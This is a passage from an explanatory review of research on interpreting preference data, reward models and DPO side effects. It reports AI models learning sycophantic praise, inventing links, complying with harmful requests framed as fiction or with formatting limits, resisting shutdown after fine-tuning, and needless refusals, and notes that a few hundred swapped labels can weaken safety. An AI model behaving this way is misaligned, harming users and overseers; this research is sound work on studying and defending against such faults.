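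The researchers trained the explainer to imitate explanations by GPT-4o. They then collected several candidate explanations for each pair of responses and trained it further with DPO, using explanations that passed both tests as chosen and others as rejected. The labels in this preference dataset therefore come from a reward model's reactions, not from anyone's opinion of the explanations.

| Reward model | Predefined attributes | GPT-4o | RewardExplainer before DPO | RewardExplainer after DPO |
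|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX (Llama 3, 8 billion parameters) | 21.1% | 35.6% | 32.3% | 48.4% |
| Skywork (Qwen3, 1.7 billion) | 23.1% | 35.0% | 27.1% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral (7 billion) | 19.2% | 38.1% | 38.0% | 42.9% |

The table shows how many explanations from a 4-billion-parameter explainer passed both tests. Training on the reward model's reactions clearly helped, but more than half of the explanations still failed at least one test. If each edit were as likely to raise the score as to lower it, about a quarter would pass both by chance. The edits may also change more than the researchers intended. For example, adding ordered steps can make a response longer and clearer.

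He and colleagues used the explanations to look for superficial preferences in RM-Mistral and listed six, including padding, polished language and more assertive wording. They added these qualities to rejected responses, kept them labeled as rejected, and trained the reward model further. Accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests whether a reward model resists bad answers with superficial appeal, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so the discovered preferences account for only about 2.5 points of the gain.

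One of the six is "credibility through quantified uncertainty". In the researchers' example, a response adds a confidence level of 80–90% that nothing in the prompt supports, and a reward model shouldn't score a response higher for that. But justified uncertainty can be worded in much the same way. HH-RLHF's annotators already penalised responses that express uncertainty, and careless training against this "bias" could strengthen that penalty.

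### From Weights to Words: preferences that people can edit

RewardExplainer explains scores after the fact. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) instead built a preference model from named qualities so that people could correct it. A language model lists reasons for choosing each option in many pairs and condenses them into 10 or 15 qualities, such as emotional depth for films. It then judges which options have more of each quality, and a regression finds the direction in a text-embedding space that best matches those judgements for each quality. The preference model represents a person's preferences as one weight per quality. The method uses embeddings of the options and doesn't examine the inside of an existing reward model.

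The researchers tested it with 450 people who each made 20 choices about moral dilemmas and 449 who each made 20 choices about films. Ten named dimensions predicted choices better than ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films, and at least as well as ten principal components. Using named dimensions therefore did not reduce accuracy here, probably because 20 choices are too few to estimate thousands of separate weights.

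Some participants also saw what the model had inferred from each choice, for example that they love emotional depth, and could correct it. Letting them keep or remove each inference improved predictions by 4.5 points for dilemmas but not for films, where the change of −0.7 points could be chance. Letting them adjust the strength of each inference on a five-level scale improved predictions by 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films.

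Participants preferred the summaries that included their corrections in every version of the experiment. They did so even for films in the keep-or-remove version, where the corrections hadn't improved predictions, so their approval is weak evidence that a description of their preferences is accurate. Wojtowicz and colleagues also produced 15 dimensions for chatbot responses, including conciseness, structure and clarity, but didn't test them with people. These captured only 6% of the variation between responses, compared with about 15% for films and dilemmas, so the gains in accuracy may not carry over to the kind of data used to train language models.

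## Can the data predict what a model will learn from it?

A dataset's features and a reward model's scores don't directly show how the language model will behave after training. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Goodfire, try to predict that behaviour from the preference pairs before training. Their main test uses Dolci, a dataset in which most labels simply mark a larger model's answer as chosen.

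### Splitting the reward into concepts

The prediction starts from the formula behind DPO, in which ideal training multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β). Bhalla and colleagues suppose that the reward r is a sum of scores for separate concepts, such as accuracy, politeness and bold type. The exponential of a sum is a product, so each concept contributes its own factor:

new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(r₁/β) × e^(r₂/β) × …

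The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose β is 0.1 and the labels add 0.1 points to the reward for bold type. Training then multiplies the odds of a bold answer over the same answer in plain text by about 2.7. If the model used to write the two versions equally often, it will now use bold 73% of the time, whether or not the developer intended it.

Training should therefore move a model towards any concept that is more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones. This follows if the concepts are independent, so that the reward for bold type is the same with or without a table, and if the model is perfectly trained. A real model sees a limited number of pairs, usually once each.

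### Comparing one cluster of pairs with the rest

To get a list of concepts, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B, after fine-tuning the model on example answers but before DPO. Many of the autoencoder's roughly 65,000 features were too narrow to describe a behaviour, so they grouped features that tend to be active on the same texts and treated each of the resulting 814 groups as one concept.

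Their first procedure searches for parts of the dataset where chosen responses show more of a given response concept than rejected ones. It first sorts the pairs by subject into 512 clusters, typically with about 400 pairs each. The sorting uses the combined content of both responses and ignores which one was chosen. Two pairs about violent fiction can therefore be in the same cluster even if the chosen response is a refusal in one and a story in the other. If the sorting had used the difference between chosen and rejected responses, finding such a difference inside a cluster would prove nothing.

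Each pair then gets a score u for each concept. A feature counts as present in a response if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens. It contributes +1 if it is present only in the chosen response, −1 if it is present only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. The average over the concept's features is u, and the test statistic is

Δ = average u inside the cluster − average u in the rest of the dataset

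Suppose u for a refusal concept averages −0.25 in the violent-fiction cluster and −0.05 elsewhere. Then Δ is −0.20, so the labels discourage refusals more strongly in this cluster than in the rest of the data.

Subtracting the outside average removes differences that run through the whole dataset. For example, if chosen responses are generally longer, they may activate more features of almost every kind, and without the subtraction every concept would seem to be rewarded in every cluster. Because of the subtraction, however, Δ is better at locating a preference than at measuring its overall strength. If chosen responses use more bold type to the same extent everywhere, Δ is zero in every cluster, although the trained model will probably use more bold type.

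The researchers also calculate Δ separately on two halves of the data and discard any result whose sign changes. Pure noise would pass that check about half the time, so they rank the remaining results by the smaller of the two values.

The second procedure starts from the prompts. It groups features that tend to be active on the same prompts, such as requests for taboo fiction. Separately, it groups features whose differences between chosen and rejected responses rise and fall together. For each prompt group, it takes the pairs whose prompts fit best and compares their responses with those in all other pairs, much as the first procedure does. This can separate a desirable preference for refusing dangerous requests from an undesirable preference for refusing harmless requests for advice. An average over the whole dataset would mix the two. GPT-5 mini describes the groups, and a person can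 read the pairs behind each result.

### What an R² of 0.9 means here

Bhalla and colleagues then trained the model on Dolci with DPO. They gave the model prompts from Dolci before and after this training and measured how much more or less common each concept became in its answers. The R² between the predicted and observed changes was 0.9 for the first procedure and 0.58 for the second.

R² is the share of variation in the observed changes explained by a straight-line relationship with the predictions. The two values correspond to correlations of about 0.95 and 0.76. R² here measures agreement across groups of features, so a value of 0.9 doesn't mean the method predicts 90% of a model's new behaviours. A few concepts that changed a lot can also dominate the figure. The researchers expected the second procedure to do worse because many of its prompt clusters each contain only about 0.1% of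 the data, or 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably.

The test was also fairly easy. Its prompts came from the training data, so it mainly shows that the model moved towards the chosen responses on requests it had been trained on, and doesn't show what happens in unfamiliar conversations. The same autoencoder supplied both the predictions and the measurements, so the test would miss any change that the autoencoder's features don't capture. The test also didn't include a simpler predictor for comparison, such as one based on text embeddings, so we can't tell how much the autoencoder contributed.

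Dolci's labels probably helped too. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, examined the larger-model-wins rule in datasets where the same two models write every pair. If the larger model has some habit in a share p of its answers and the smaller model has it in a share q, the habit alone identifies the chosen response with accuracy

½ + ½ · |p − q|

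If the larger model uses bold type in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, bold type predicts the winner 75% of the time, regardless of which answer is better. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help. When Curci and colleagues trained a small OLMo 2 model on responses from many models, ranked by an AI judge, its average benchmark score rose by 4.8 points. When they used responses from single pairs of models, the score fell by 0.1 points on average.

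Dolci also includes some pairs labelled by an AI judge, so this analysis applies only to part of it. A rule that always picks the larger model's response produces very consistent differences, which are easy to learn and predict. Human annotators contradict themselves and one another, so predictions may be less accurate on a dataset such as Community Alignment. The results on Dolci are also not evidence of what people like.

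Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* claims to predict which behaviours reinforcement learning will amplify, although its tests used DPO. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result, because it is building the method into Silico, its platform for developing models.

### Weaker refusals, invented links and flattery about physics

The researchers ran separate tests of some of the most striking predictions. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B before and after DPO on Dolci. Each of the last four rows uses 100 prompts written for that test.

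| Behaviour | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses, averaged over several safety tests | 15.7% | 21.7% |
| Invented web addresses in answers about sensitive topics | 37 | 412 |
| Praise for users who ask about physics (1–7) | 1.32 | 2.18 |
| Typical elements of an unusual kind of fan fiction (1–7) | 3.26 | 3.87 |
| Naming the benchmark that matches a description | 8% | 25% |

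The weakened refusals are the most serious result. Harmful responses became more common in all four models that the researchers tested, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters. Many of the pairs responsible for the change present a harmful request as fiction. The chosen response complies and the rejected one refuses, probably because the larger model was more willing to write the story. DPO also raised the share of harmless requests that Llama answered from 88.8% to 98.8%, so the model had become more compliant in general.

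The invented links came from pairs in which users asked for resources on sensitive topics. After DPO, the model offered many more links, but almost none worked. A pair can train a model to include links, but the model can only give working ones if it has also learned real addresses.

In one of the physics pairs, a user complains that nobody can explain what a photon is. The chosen response calls the user's concern "profoundly valid" before explaining, while the rejected one goes straight to a definition. The chosen response may also have explained photons better, but the model learned to give more praise. DPO made little difference on 15 general sycophancy tests because the model already scored high. A developer who relied on those tests would have missed the change, which is a good reason to search the data for problems that nobody has thought to test for.

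The fan fiction is an even better example, because no ordinary evaluation would cover it. In these stories, characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills nearby fish. The chosen responses describe the scene in detail, and the rejected ones politely decline.

Bhalla and colleagues chose these cases because they were interesting, and don't report how many other high-ranking predictions were wrong. The cases show that the method can reveal real changes, but a developer would also want to know how often it predicts changes that don't happen.

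### Remedies that leave the labels alone

A developer who knows about an unwanted concept can correct the labels, which the next section covers. Bhalla and colleagues instead describe several ways to try to "explain away" the concept, so that the model is less likely to learn it.

Reward shaping adds a term to the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β · [log-ratio of the chosen response − log-ratio of the rejected response] + λ · [s(chosen) − s(rejected)])

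Here, s measures how strongly a response expresses the concept, and λ sets the strength of the correction. At the start of DPO, both log-ratios are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. If the chosen response is much more flattering than the rejected one, so that the added term is 2, the weight falls to 0.12 and the model learns little from that pair. If the rejected response is the flattering one and the term is −2, the weight rises to 0.88. Reversing the sign of λ encourages the concept instead.

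Activation steering adds the concept's direction to the model's internal activations during training. The concept then appears without any lasting change to the model, and developers remove the direction afterwards. Inoculation prompting does the same with an instruction in the prompt. For example, the researchers told the model to use emojis liberally in some training prompts and left that instruction out when they tested it. Token filtering excludes words that express the concept from the training loss.

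The researchers first tried these remedies on traits they had planted. They rewrote about 5% of the fine-tuning examples and replaced the responses in about 5% of the preference pairs, and the model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to one set of test questions. All four remedies greatly reduced this. Token filtering worked less well for cheerfulness or formality, which don't depend on particular words. The goblin experiment, as the paper describes it, tests only the removal of a known fault, because the researchers built their goblin detector from examples of the trait they had planted. Goodfire nevertheless presents the experiment as proof that it can find a known fault as well as remove it.

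In the next experiment, the researchers tried to suppress one kind of formatting that Dolci encourages, such as bold type, tables or em dashes, and leave the others unchanged. Token filtering and reward shaping worked best, generally with little loss on benchmarks of general ability. But suppressing one kind usually suppressed the others too, because many detectors responded to elaborate formatting in general. Detectors built from a single autoencoder feature were more selective but removed less formatting overall, perhaps because separate features represent bold type in different contexts.

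For refusals, the researchers compared reward shaping with filtering, which removed the 5% of pairs that most strongly favour compliance over refusal. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of harmful responses, followed by the percentage of harmless requests that the model answered. The Tulu model was trained on the Tulu 3 mixture, which an AI judge labelled, and the other models were trained on Dolci.

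| Model | Before DPO | Standard DPO | DPO with filtering | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 / 88.8 | 21.7 / 98.8 | 15.6 / 96.0 | 4.0 / 84.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0 / 89.6 | 13.2 / 98.0 | 5.8 / 93.2 | 1.4 / 80.4 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0 / 90.0 | 14.3 / 100.0 | 5.1 / 97.6 | 3.4 / 96.4 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4 / 88.4 | 19.7 / 97.6 | 5.0 / 94.0 | 0.3 / 85.6 |

Bhalla and colleagues favour reward shaping, which gave the fewest harmful responses, but it left three of the four models answering fewer harmless requests than before DPO. With filtering, every model answered more harmless requests than before DPO and gave fewer harmful responses, though Llama's harmful responses barely fell. A developer who wants to avoid needless refusals might therefore prefer filtering. For the two smaller models, the researchers reported the best of several settings for each method, so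 those figures may be somewhat optimistic.

The other remedies were less reliable. Inoculation prompting did not consistently improve refusals, and the researchers dropped it. Activation steering on the chosen responses reduced the Tulu model's harmful responses only from 19.7% to 17.9%, while steering on the rejected responses reduced them to 8.8%. Steering on the chosen responses also made models less responsive to the refusal direction, possibly because training compensated for the steering.

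None of the remedies worked well on the narrower behaviours. Removing 9,732 pairs with links in the chosen response reduced invented links the most, from 412 to 354, but the model had invented only 37 before DPO. Reward shaping lowered the score for praise in physics answers from 2.18 to 1.80, still well above the original 1.32. Only the reduction in links was statistically significant.

Removing the whole cluster of fan fiction prompts left the score at 3.91, slightly higher than the 3.87 from standard DPO. Removing the cluster about benchmarks didn't help either. This is a problem for Goodfire's claim that the method identifies the examples responsible for a behaviour, because training without those examples should have prevented most of the increase. The researchers found a much larger set of similar fan fiction in the earlier fine-tuning data, and suggest that related preference pairs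 amplified what the model had already learned there. The method can therefore predict how a model will change without correctly identifying which pairs cause the change. The evidence for Goodfire's claim is much better for harmful requests, where removing the suspect pairs did reverse the damage.

### Predicting changes in Olmo's values

A separate team, Sun, Conmy and Engels (2026), studied how DPO changes the values that a model expresses. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, they tested Olmo-3-7B-Instruct at each stage of its training. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a longer account of the project, describes the test's 43,960 requests, each of which implicitly sets two values from a list of 265 against each other. An AI judge rated how far each answer favoured either value, and a Bradley–Terry model turned the results into a score for each value.

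Olmo's safety-related values became stronger when it learned from example answers and weaker during DPO. They changed little in the reinforcement learning that followed, which rewarded only answers that a program could check. This supports Goodfire's result on refusals, which came from the same preference data but a different measure.

The team also tried to predict the changes without training or an autoencoder. They averaged the difference in activations between chosen and rejected responses and measured how far it pointed in the direction of each value. The predicted changes had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual ones, where 1 would mean that both were in the same order.

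Much of this success may come from predicting one broad change in the model's behavior. On the original test, the answers that best express some values are refusals, such as declining to copy something out of respect for intellectual property. Sun, Conmy and Engels found that most of the change during DPO came from Olmo refusing less often, and concluded that their method was probably detecting just this drop in refusals. A single correct prediction about refusals would put many of the 265 values in roughly the right order. Goodfire's R² of 0.9 could have a similar explanation if many of its concepts rise and fall together.

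The method failed when the team trained Olmo on HH-RLHF's harmlessness pairs, which have human labels. The chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted a safer model, but Olmo became less safe. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* attributes this to the fact that even the chosen responses were much less safe than what Olmo would have written itself. The pairs didn't include Olmo's own answers, so comparing chosen with rejected responses gave the wrong prediction. To predict what a model will learn, a developer also has to know how it already behaves.

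Both projects depended on the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes Dolci along with Olmo's intermediate versions and training recipes. Goodfire could therefore change one stage of training and compare the result with the official models. Ai2 (2026) describes Goodfire's findings more cautiously than Goodfire does and credits the company with tracing only "part of" the loss of safety to Dolci's pairs. Ai2's account isn't an independent check, since it relies on Goodfire's experiments and promotes Ai2's open data. It also attributes the change in fan fiction to Olmo, but the paper measured it in Llama.

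### Can people or AI models foresee side effects?

A simpler approach is to read the data and guess. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues tested this in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (November 2026), using example answers for ordinary fine-tuning rather than preference pairs. Their automated searches produced 6,575 small datasets that look ordinary but give a model one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or encouraging drunk driving. One dataset contains everyday questions and answers, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

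Twenty-one machine-learning researchers looked at some of the datasets and tried to predict which of the eight behaviours each one would cause. They were right in 63% of 168 attempts. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because most of the datasets cause more than one of the behaviours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86% on the same datasets.

The gap between people and the AI model needs careful interpretation because about 67% of the datasets made the model trained on them resist shutdown. Someone who always gave that answer would have done slightly better than the human experts, and GPT-5.6 Sol often gave the same answer when it missed the behaviour that the dataset was designed to cause. GPT-5.6 Sol still has a clear lead if only the intended behaviour counts as correct, scoring 57% against 21% for the experts and 12.5% for chance. Ye and colleagues selected datasets whose effects are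 hard to foresee, so people may do better on ordinary training data.

Goodfire argues that a language model reading a dataset has to guess what training on it will teach, while Goodfire's method measures this. Results from Ye and colleagues suggest that such guesses can be quite good, but those results come from small synthetic datasets and a different kind of training. A fair comparison would be to give a language model sample pairs from Dolci's clusters, ask it to predict the effects of DPO, and score its answers against the observed changes that Goodfire used.

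## How are unsafe preference labels found and corrected?

Movva and colleagues found that refusing the user's request makes a response 31 percentage points less likely to win on LMArena, the largest effect they found in that dataset. The refusal feature is active in 16% of pairs. The researchers read the pairs where it was strongest and found that one response correctly refused a toxic request while the other often supplied the content, and that voters overwhelmingly chose the response that complied.

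Annoyance at refusals doesn't fully explain these votes, and some voters apparently wanted the sexual content itself. A separate feature for avoiding sexual or intimate roleplay lowers a response's chance of winning by 14 points. This penalty remained after the researchers adjusted for the refusal feature, and it didn't change when they removed every pair where an AI judge had found an explicit refusal (8.8% of the data). The evidence is mixed, though, because a third feature, for producing explicit content instead of refusing, has almost no effect (+1).

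Labels from AI models can also reward unsafe answers. In the Tulu 3 mixture, where GPT-4o was the judge, a response gains 10 points if it fulfills a request that violates content guidelines instead of refusing it. In PKU-SafeRLHF, which people and AI labelled together under written safety rules, a response loses between 21 and 34 points for each of three similar features.

### Swapping votes against refusals

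Researchers can use a feature's activation to find the pairs responsible for an unwanted preference. Movva and colleagues ranked LMArena's pairs by how strongly the refusal feature was active and swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of the top pairs. Voters had almost always chosen the unsafe response in such pairs, so nearly every swap made a refusal the chosen response.

The researchers then trained one reward model with 3 billion parameters on the original votes and others on the relabelled data. They tested them on RewardBench 2, where a reward model must score the best of four responses highest, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. The model trained on the original votes was right on only 8.9% of the safety questions, far below chance, which means it had learned to score the safe response below the others. After 1,000 swaps, accuracy rose to 46.2%. Scores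 on the rest of the test, including mathematics and instruction-following, stayed within the margin of error.

The 37% gain in the paper's summary is a difference in percentage points. Accuracy rose about fivefold, but the model trained on the relabelled data still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. Movva and colleagues tested only reward models and didn't train a chatbot on the new scores, so we don't know how much more often one would refuse harmful requests, or whether it would also refuse harmless ones. They also didn't compare swapping the labels on the 1,000 pairs with removing the pairs.

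The 1,000 swaps affected about 0.4% of LMArena's roughly 240,000 entries, or a somewhat larger share of those the researchers kept. The swaps probably had a large effect because they were concentrated on one kind of request, and few other pairs in the dataset train a model to score refusals.

### The effect on model rankings

LMArena's votes are also used to rank chatbots, so Movva and colleagues recalculated the ratings after making the same 1,000 swaps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 Elo points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A 112-point lead corresponds to winning about 66% of comparisons. Llama 4 Maverick fell five places, and the ratings of 16 of the 30 models changed by at least 50 points. Newer models with high original ratings tended to lose the most, which the researchers take as a sign that these models refuse less often.

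These ratings aren't a corrected version of LMArena's public leaderboard. The researchers probably calculated them from a much smaller set of votes, because a thousand swaps among 240,000 votes could hardly move so many models so far. The new ranking also counts refusals in the swapped pairs as wins, whether or not they were warranted. Still, the size of the changes suggests that refusing can lower a model's rating considerably, which gives developers who want a high rank a reason to make their models more permissive.

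### Tracing a harmful behaviour back to its pairs

A developer can also start from a fault in a trained model and look for the pairs that caused it. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, does this for OLMo 2. Before DPO, the 7-billion-parameter version refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused unless the user added a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words". With that limit, it complied in 95% of attempts. The fault was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version.

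GPT-4o picked the winning response in each pair in this dataset, so its labels don't record human preferences. The rejected response is a random choice from the other answers to the same prompt.

To isolate the fault, Xiao and Aranguri had another model, Grok 4, write 8,000 harmful requests, and added formatting instructions to them. They kept 150 requests that produced a harmful answer only after DPO and only with the formatting instruction. They then ran each model's answer to these requests through the version of OLMo 2 from just before DPO, and averaged its internal activations over the tokens of each answer. If a(…) stands for this average, the behaviour vector is

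v = average over the 150 requests of [a(answer after DPO) − a(answer before DPO)]

Each preference pair gets a vector of its own:

d = a(chosen response) − a(rejected response)

The pair's score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

score = (v · d) / (‖v‖ × ‖d‖)

A score of 1 would mean the chosen response differs from the rejected one exactly as the faulty model differs from its earlier version. A score of 0 means the two differences are unrelated, and a negative score means the pair favours the opposite behaviour. Scores in this dataset ranged from −0.63 to 0.59.

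To check that the vector represents the fault, the researchers added it to the earlier model's activations. The model then complied with many more harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, but its compliance with other harmful requests barely increased.

Finally, they changed the dataset in several ways and repeated DPO from the same starting point. They tested the resulting models on 120 harmful requests with formatting instructions, taken from real chatbot conversations, and had GPT-5 mini score the answers.

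| Change to the dataset | Reduction in harmful answers | Effect on school mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% | None noticeable |
| Swap the labels on the same 30,000 pairs | 78% | Small loss |
| Remove all pairs with answers from four of the 20 source models | 84% | No significant change |

The percentages are relative reductions, so removing the 30,000 pairs still left 37% of the harmful answers. The last row isn't directly comparable with the others, partly because it probably involved removing more data. The top 30,000 pairs are 8% of the dataset's 378,000, whereas dropping every pair with an answer from any of four models would remove about 37% if all 20 models appeared equally often. Xiao and Aranguri also tried four ways of choosing which models to remove, each of which picked a different set, and 84% is the best result. Dropping a source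 model is easy, but it also discards many harmless pairs.

### Accuracy and cost of an AI judge

A simpler way to find unsafe labels is to have a language model rate the responses. Xiao and Aranguri had GPT-5 mini score the toxicity of every response from 0 to 100, then ranked pairs by how much more toxic the chosen response was than the rejected one. They also tried a gradient-based method, which estimates how training on each pair would change the model and compares that change with one that would make the unwanted behavior worse.

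When the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, the behaviour vector reduced harmful answers the most. When they removed the fewest pairs, the AI judge and the gradient method did better. A developer who can discard only a few thousand pairs would therefore have reason to prefer one of those two methods.

| Ranking method | Cost of ranking the whole dataset |
|---|---|
| Behaviour vector | About $30 |
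| Gradient method | About $320 |
| AI judge | About $500 |

The $30 doesn't include the work of building the vector. For each of 8,000 requests, the researchers generated 100 answers from each of two versions of the model with the formatting instructions, and another 100 from each without them. GPT-5 mini scored all 3.2 million answers, over four times as many as the AI judge read to rank the entire dataset. A smaller search might have been enough, and a developer who already has examples of a fault could skip most of it. But for a single investigation, the AI judge may be cheaper overall. It can also check a dataset before any training, whereas this vector requires a model that has already developed the fault.

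*Concept Influence* (2026) also supports vector-based rankings. It shows that they approximate a more compute-intensive method of tracing behaviour to training data, and reports that they performed competitively in safety filtering and ran 20 times faster. In one test, a model trained on only the 5% of examples that a simple vector ranked safest was as capable as one trained on the full dataset and scored substantially lower for "evil" behaviour.

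Those results come from example answers, where other work is less encouraging. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tested AI judges, probes and gradient methods on OLMo's fine-tuning examples, and for most behaviours none did better than removing examples at random. For instance, fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained words like those in "Your feelings are valid", but removing 10% of the data didn't make the model say this less often. Filtering did work when the researchers mixed harmful examples into otherwise harmless data, and the AI judge performed best.

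The failures may occur partly because a model picks up habits from the model that wrote its examples, even when few of the examples show them. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* gives this as the main cause of two unwanted behaviours in a version of Gemini. Unsafe preference pairs may be easier to find because one response complies and the other refuses, so the label directly rewards the difference. But removing pairs doesn't always work, as the fan fiction example in the previous section showed.

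### Removing the pairs that contribute least to safety

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, looked for questionable labels using the internal features of a reward model. They trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and another safety dataset, WildGuardMix. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each model's activations and gave every feature a score:

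s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

Here h⁺ is the feature's total activation on chosen responses, h⁻ is its total on rejected ones, and C is a constant that keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. If C is 100, a feature with an h⁺ of 300 and an h⁻ of 100 scores 0.4. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest positive or negative scores for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32. Features with positive scores mostly represent safe behaviour, such as refusing to give illegal advice, and those with negative scores mostly represent unsafe content, such as insults.

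Each response's score is the sum of its safe features minus the sum of its unsafe ones, divided by its length. A pair's score is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. A low score indicates that a pair does little for safety or works against it. The researchers removed low-scoring pairs without swapping any labels. The table shows accuracy after removing 4% of the pairs, measured on the safety part of RewardBench, an earlier version of the test that Movva and colleagues used.

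| How the pairs were selected for removal | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 92.3% | 94.9% |
| At random | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| By difference in reward score | 92.8% | 94.5% |
| By GPT-4o mini's ratings | 92.6% | Not tested |
| By safety features | 94.2% | 96.5% |

Feature-based removal produced small gains of 1.9 and 1.6 points. These were the best results from the five removal amounts that Shi and colleagues tried, and removing more pairs gave smaller gains. Removing pairs at random gave the smaller model scores between 91.2% and 93.0%, so part of the improvement could be chance. The paper also reports two sets of results for removing 8% of pairs, and with the lower figures the method has no real lead over selection by reward score.

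A second experiment gives stronger evidence that the features identify pairs that matter for safety. The researchers deliberately damaged the data by swapping the labels on the *highest*-scoring pairs. Swapping 0.5% of the labels, about 500 pairs, lowered the smaller model's safety accuracy from 92.3% to 83.1%, while the same number of random swaps did no harm. With 5% swapped, safety accuracy fell to 71.8% but accuracy on ordinary chat stayed at about 90%. Anyone able to edit a dataset could therefore weaken a model's safety with a few hundred well-chosen swaps.

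However, a low-scoring pair can have a correct label. In one low-scoring pair, the chosen response explains how to misuse someone's personal information, so the label is clearly wrong. In another, a writer asks how to "poison the atmosphere in a story". The chosen response gives writing advice, while the rejected one is a refusal based on a misreading of the request as being about poisoning people or the environment. That label is right, and removing the pair would discard a useful example of a needless refusal.

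### Why "safer" doesn't mean "safe"

A label can correctly identify the safer of two responses even if both are dangerous. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used GPT-4o mini to classify both responses as safe or unsafe in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 single-turn pairs from HH-RLHF. The model classified 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected responses in HH-RLHF as safe.

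Kumar and colleagues describe PKU-SafeRLHF's safety labels as "effectively inverted". Their own figures don't support this. They report how many chosen responses were unsafe, how many rejected ones were safe, and how many pairs had a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. The rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| Judge's verdict | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen safe, rejected unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
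| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Chosen unsafe, rejected safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Only the last row contains inverted safety labels. In most PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, both responses are unsafe. In most of the HH-RLHF pairs, both are safe, probably because many of their prompts are ordinary requests for help, and the label usually records which response was more helpful. Swapping labels would therefore fix very little in either dataset.

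Training on pairs in which both responses are unsafe can still make a model less safe. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the label cannot show that both responses are unacceptable. DPO has the same limitation, which probably contributed to Olmo's loss of safety after training on HH-RLHF's harmlessness pairs. Ji and colleagues' separate harm judgements avoid the problem, but a developer who keeps only the "safer" label discards those judgements.

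The audit's percentages depend on the AI judge's accuracy. The judge agreed with human annotators on 93% of 200 responses, but those responses came from other models and prompts. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, the judge labeled a response safe that the annotators had labeled unsafe. If it made the same kind of error on PKU-SafeRLHF, more of the dataset's chosen responses are unsafe than the audit found.

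Kumar and colleagues kept only the pairs in the first row, 10,931 of 92,840 (11.8%). They used this cleaned dataset for their main experiments and didn't compare it with the original data, so we can't tell how much the cleaning helped. They started with three models whose safety training had been removed. Even after standard DPO on the cleaned data, these models still gave harmful answers to 23.5% of requests on three safety tests. Ordering the pairs from easy to hard and training in stages reduced this to 9.9%.

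### Swapping or filtering?

If a pair is filtered out, the model learns nothing from it. Swapping the label instead trains the model to prefer the response that people or an AI judge rejected, which is right only if that response was better. Suppose a method flags 100 pairs in which the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused. Refusing was better in 70 of them, and complying was fine in the other 30. Keeping the labels leaves 70 wrong and 30 right. Filtering removes all 100, and swapping leaves 70 right and 30 wrong. Swapping teaches the model more about when to refuse than filtering does, but it also makes 30 correct labels wrong. If most of those 30 involve the same kind of request, such as dark comedy, the model may learn to refuse such requests in general.

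The OLMo 2 results are consistent with this. Swapping labels reduced harmful answers more than filtering did, which suggests that many of the refusals were better by the test's standard. But math performance fell slightly as the researchers swapped more labels, probably because some of the 30,000 pairs had little to do with safety, so swapping them rewarded worse answers.

The top-ranked pairs also show how much identifying unsafe labels depends on judgement. In OLMo 2's data, four of the five highest-scoring pairs are requests for crude or sexual comedy, and the fifth is a request for a poem mocking a public figure's looks. LMArena's published examples are also fiction, most of it crude or sexual. None of these requests is for help with a crime or a weapon. Refusal is clearly right for some of them, such as stories that sexualise a child or degrade a real person, but many people would see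 nothing wrong with complying with others, such as the request for the mocking poem.

A developer could sort the flagged pairs by type of request before changing any labels. Swapping the labels makes sense where the policy is clear and the rejected response is a good refusal. Removing the pair is safer in disputed cases. Where both responses are poor, a model would learn more from a newly written one, such as a comic sketch that leaves out the explicit parts.

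### Needless refusals and who sets the standard

Any method that rewards refusals could also make a model refuse harmless requests. Xiao and Aranguri tested for this with XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. They report in the main text that filtering didn't hurt performance on this test, but in the appendix they report that filtering and swapping both slightly increased needless refusals.

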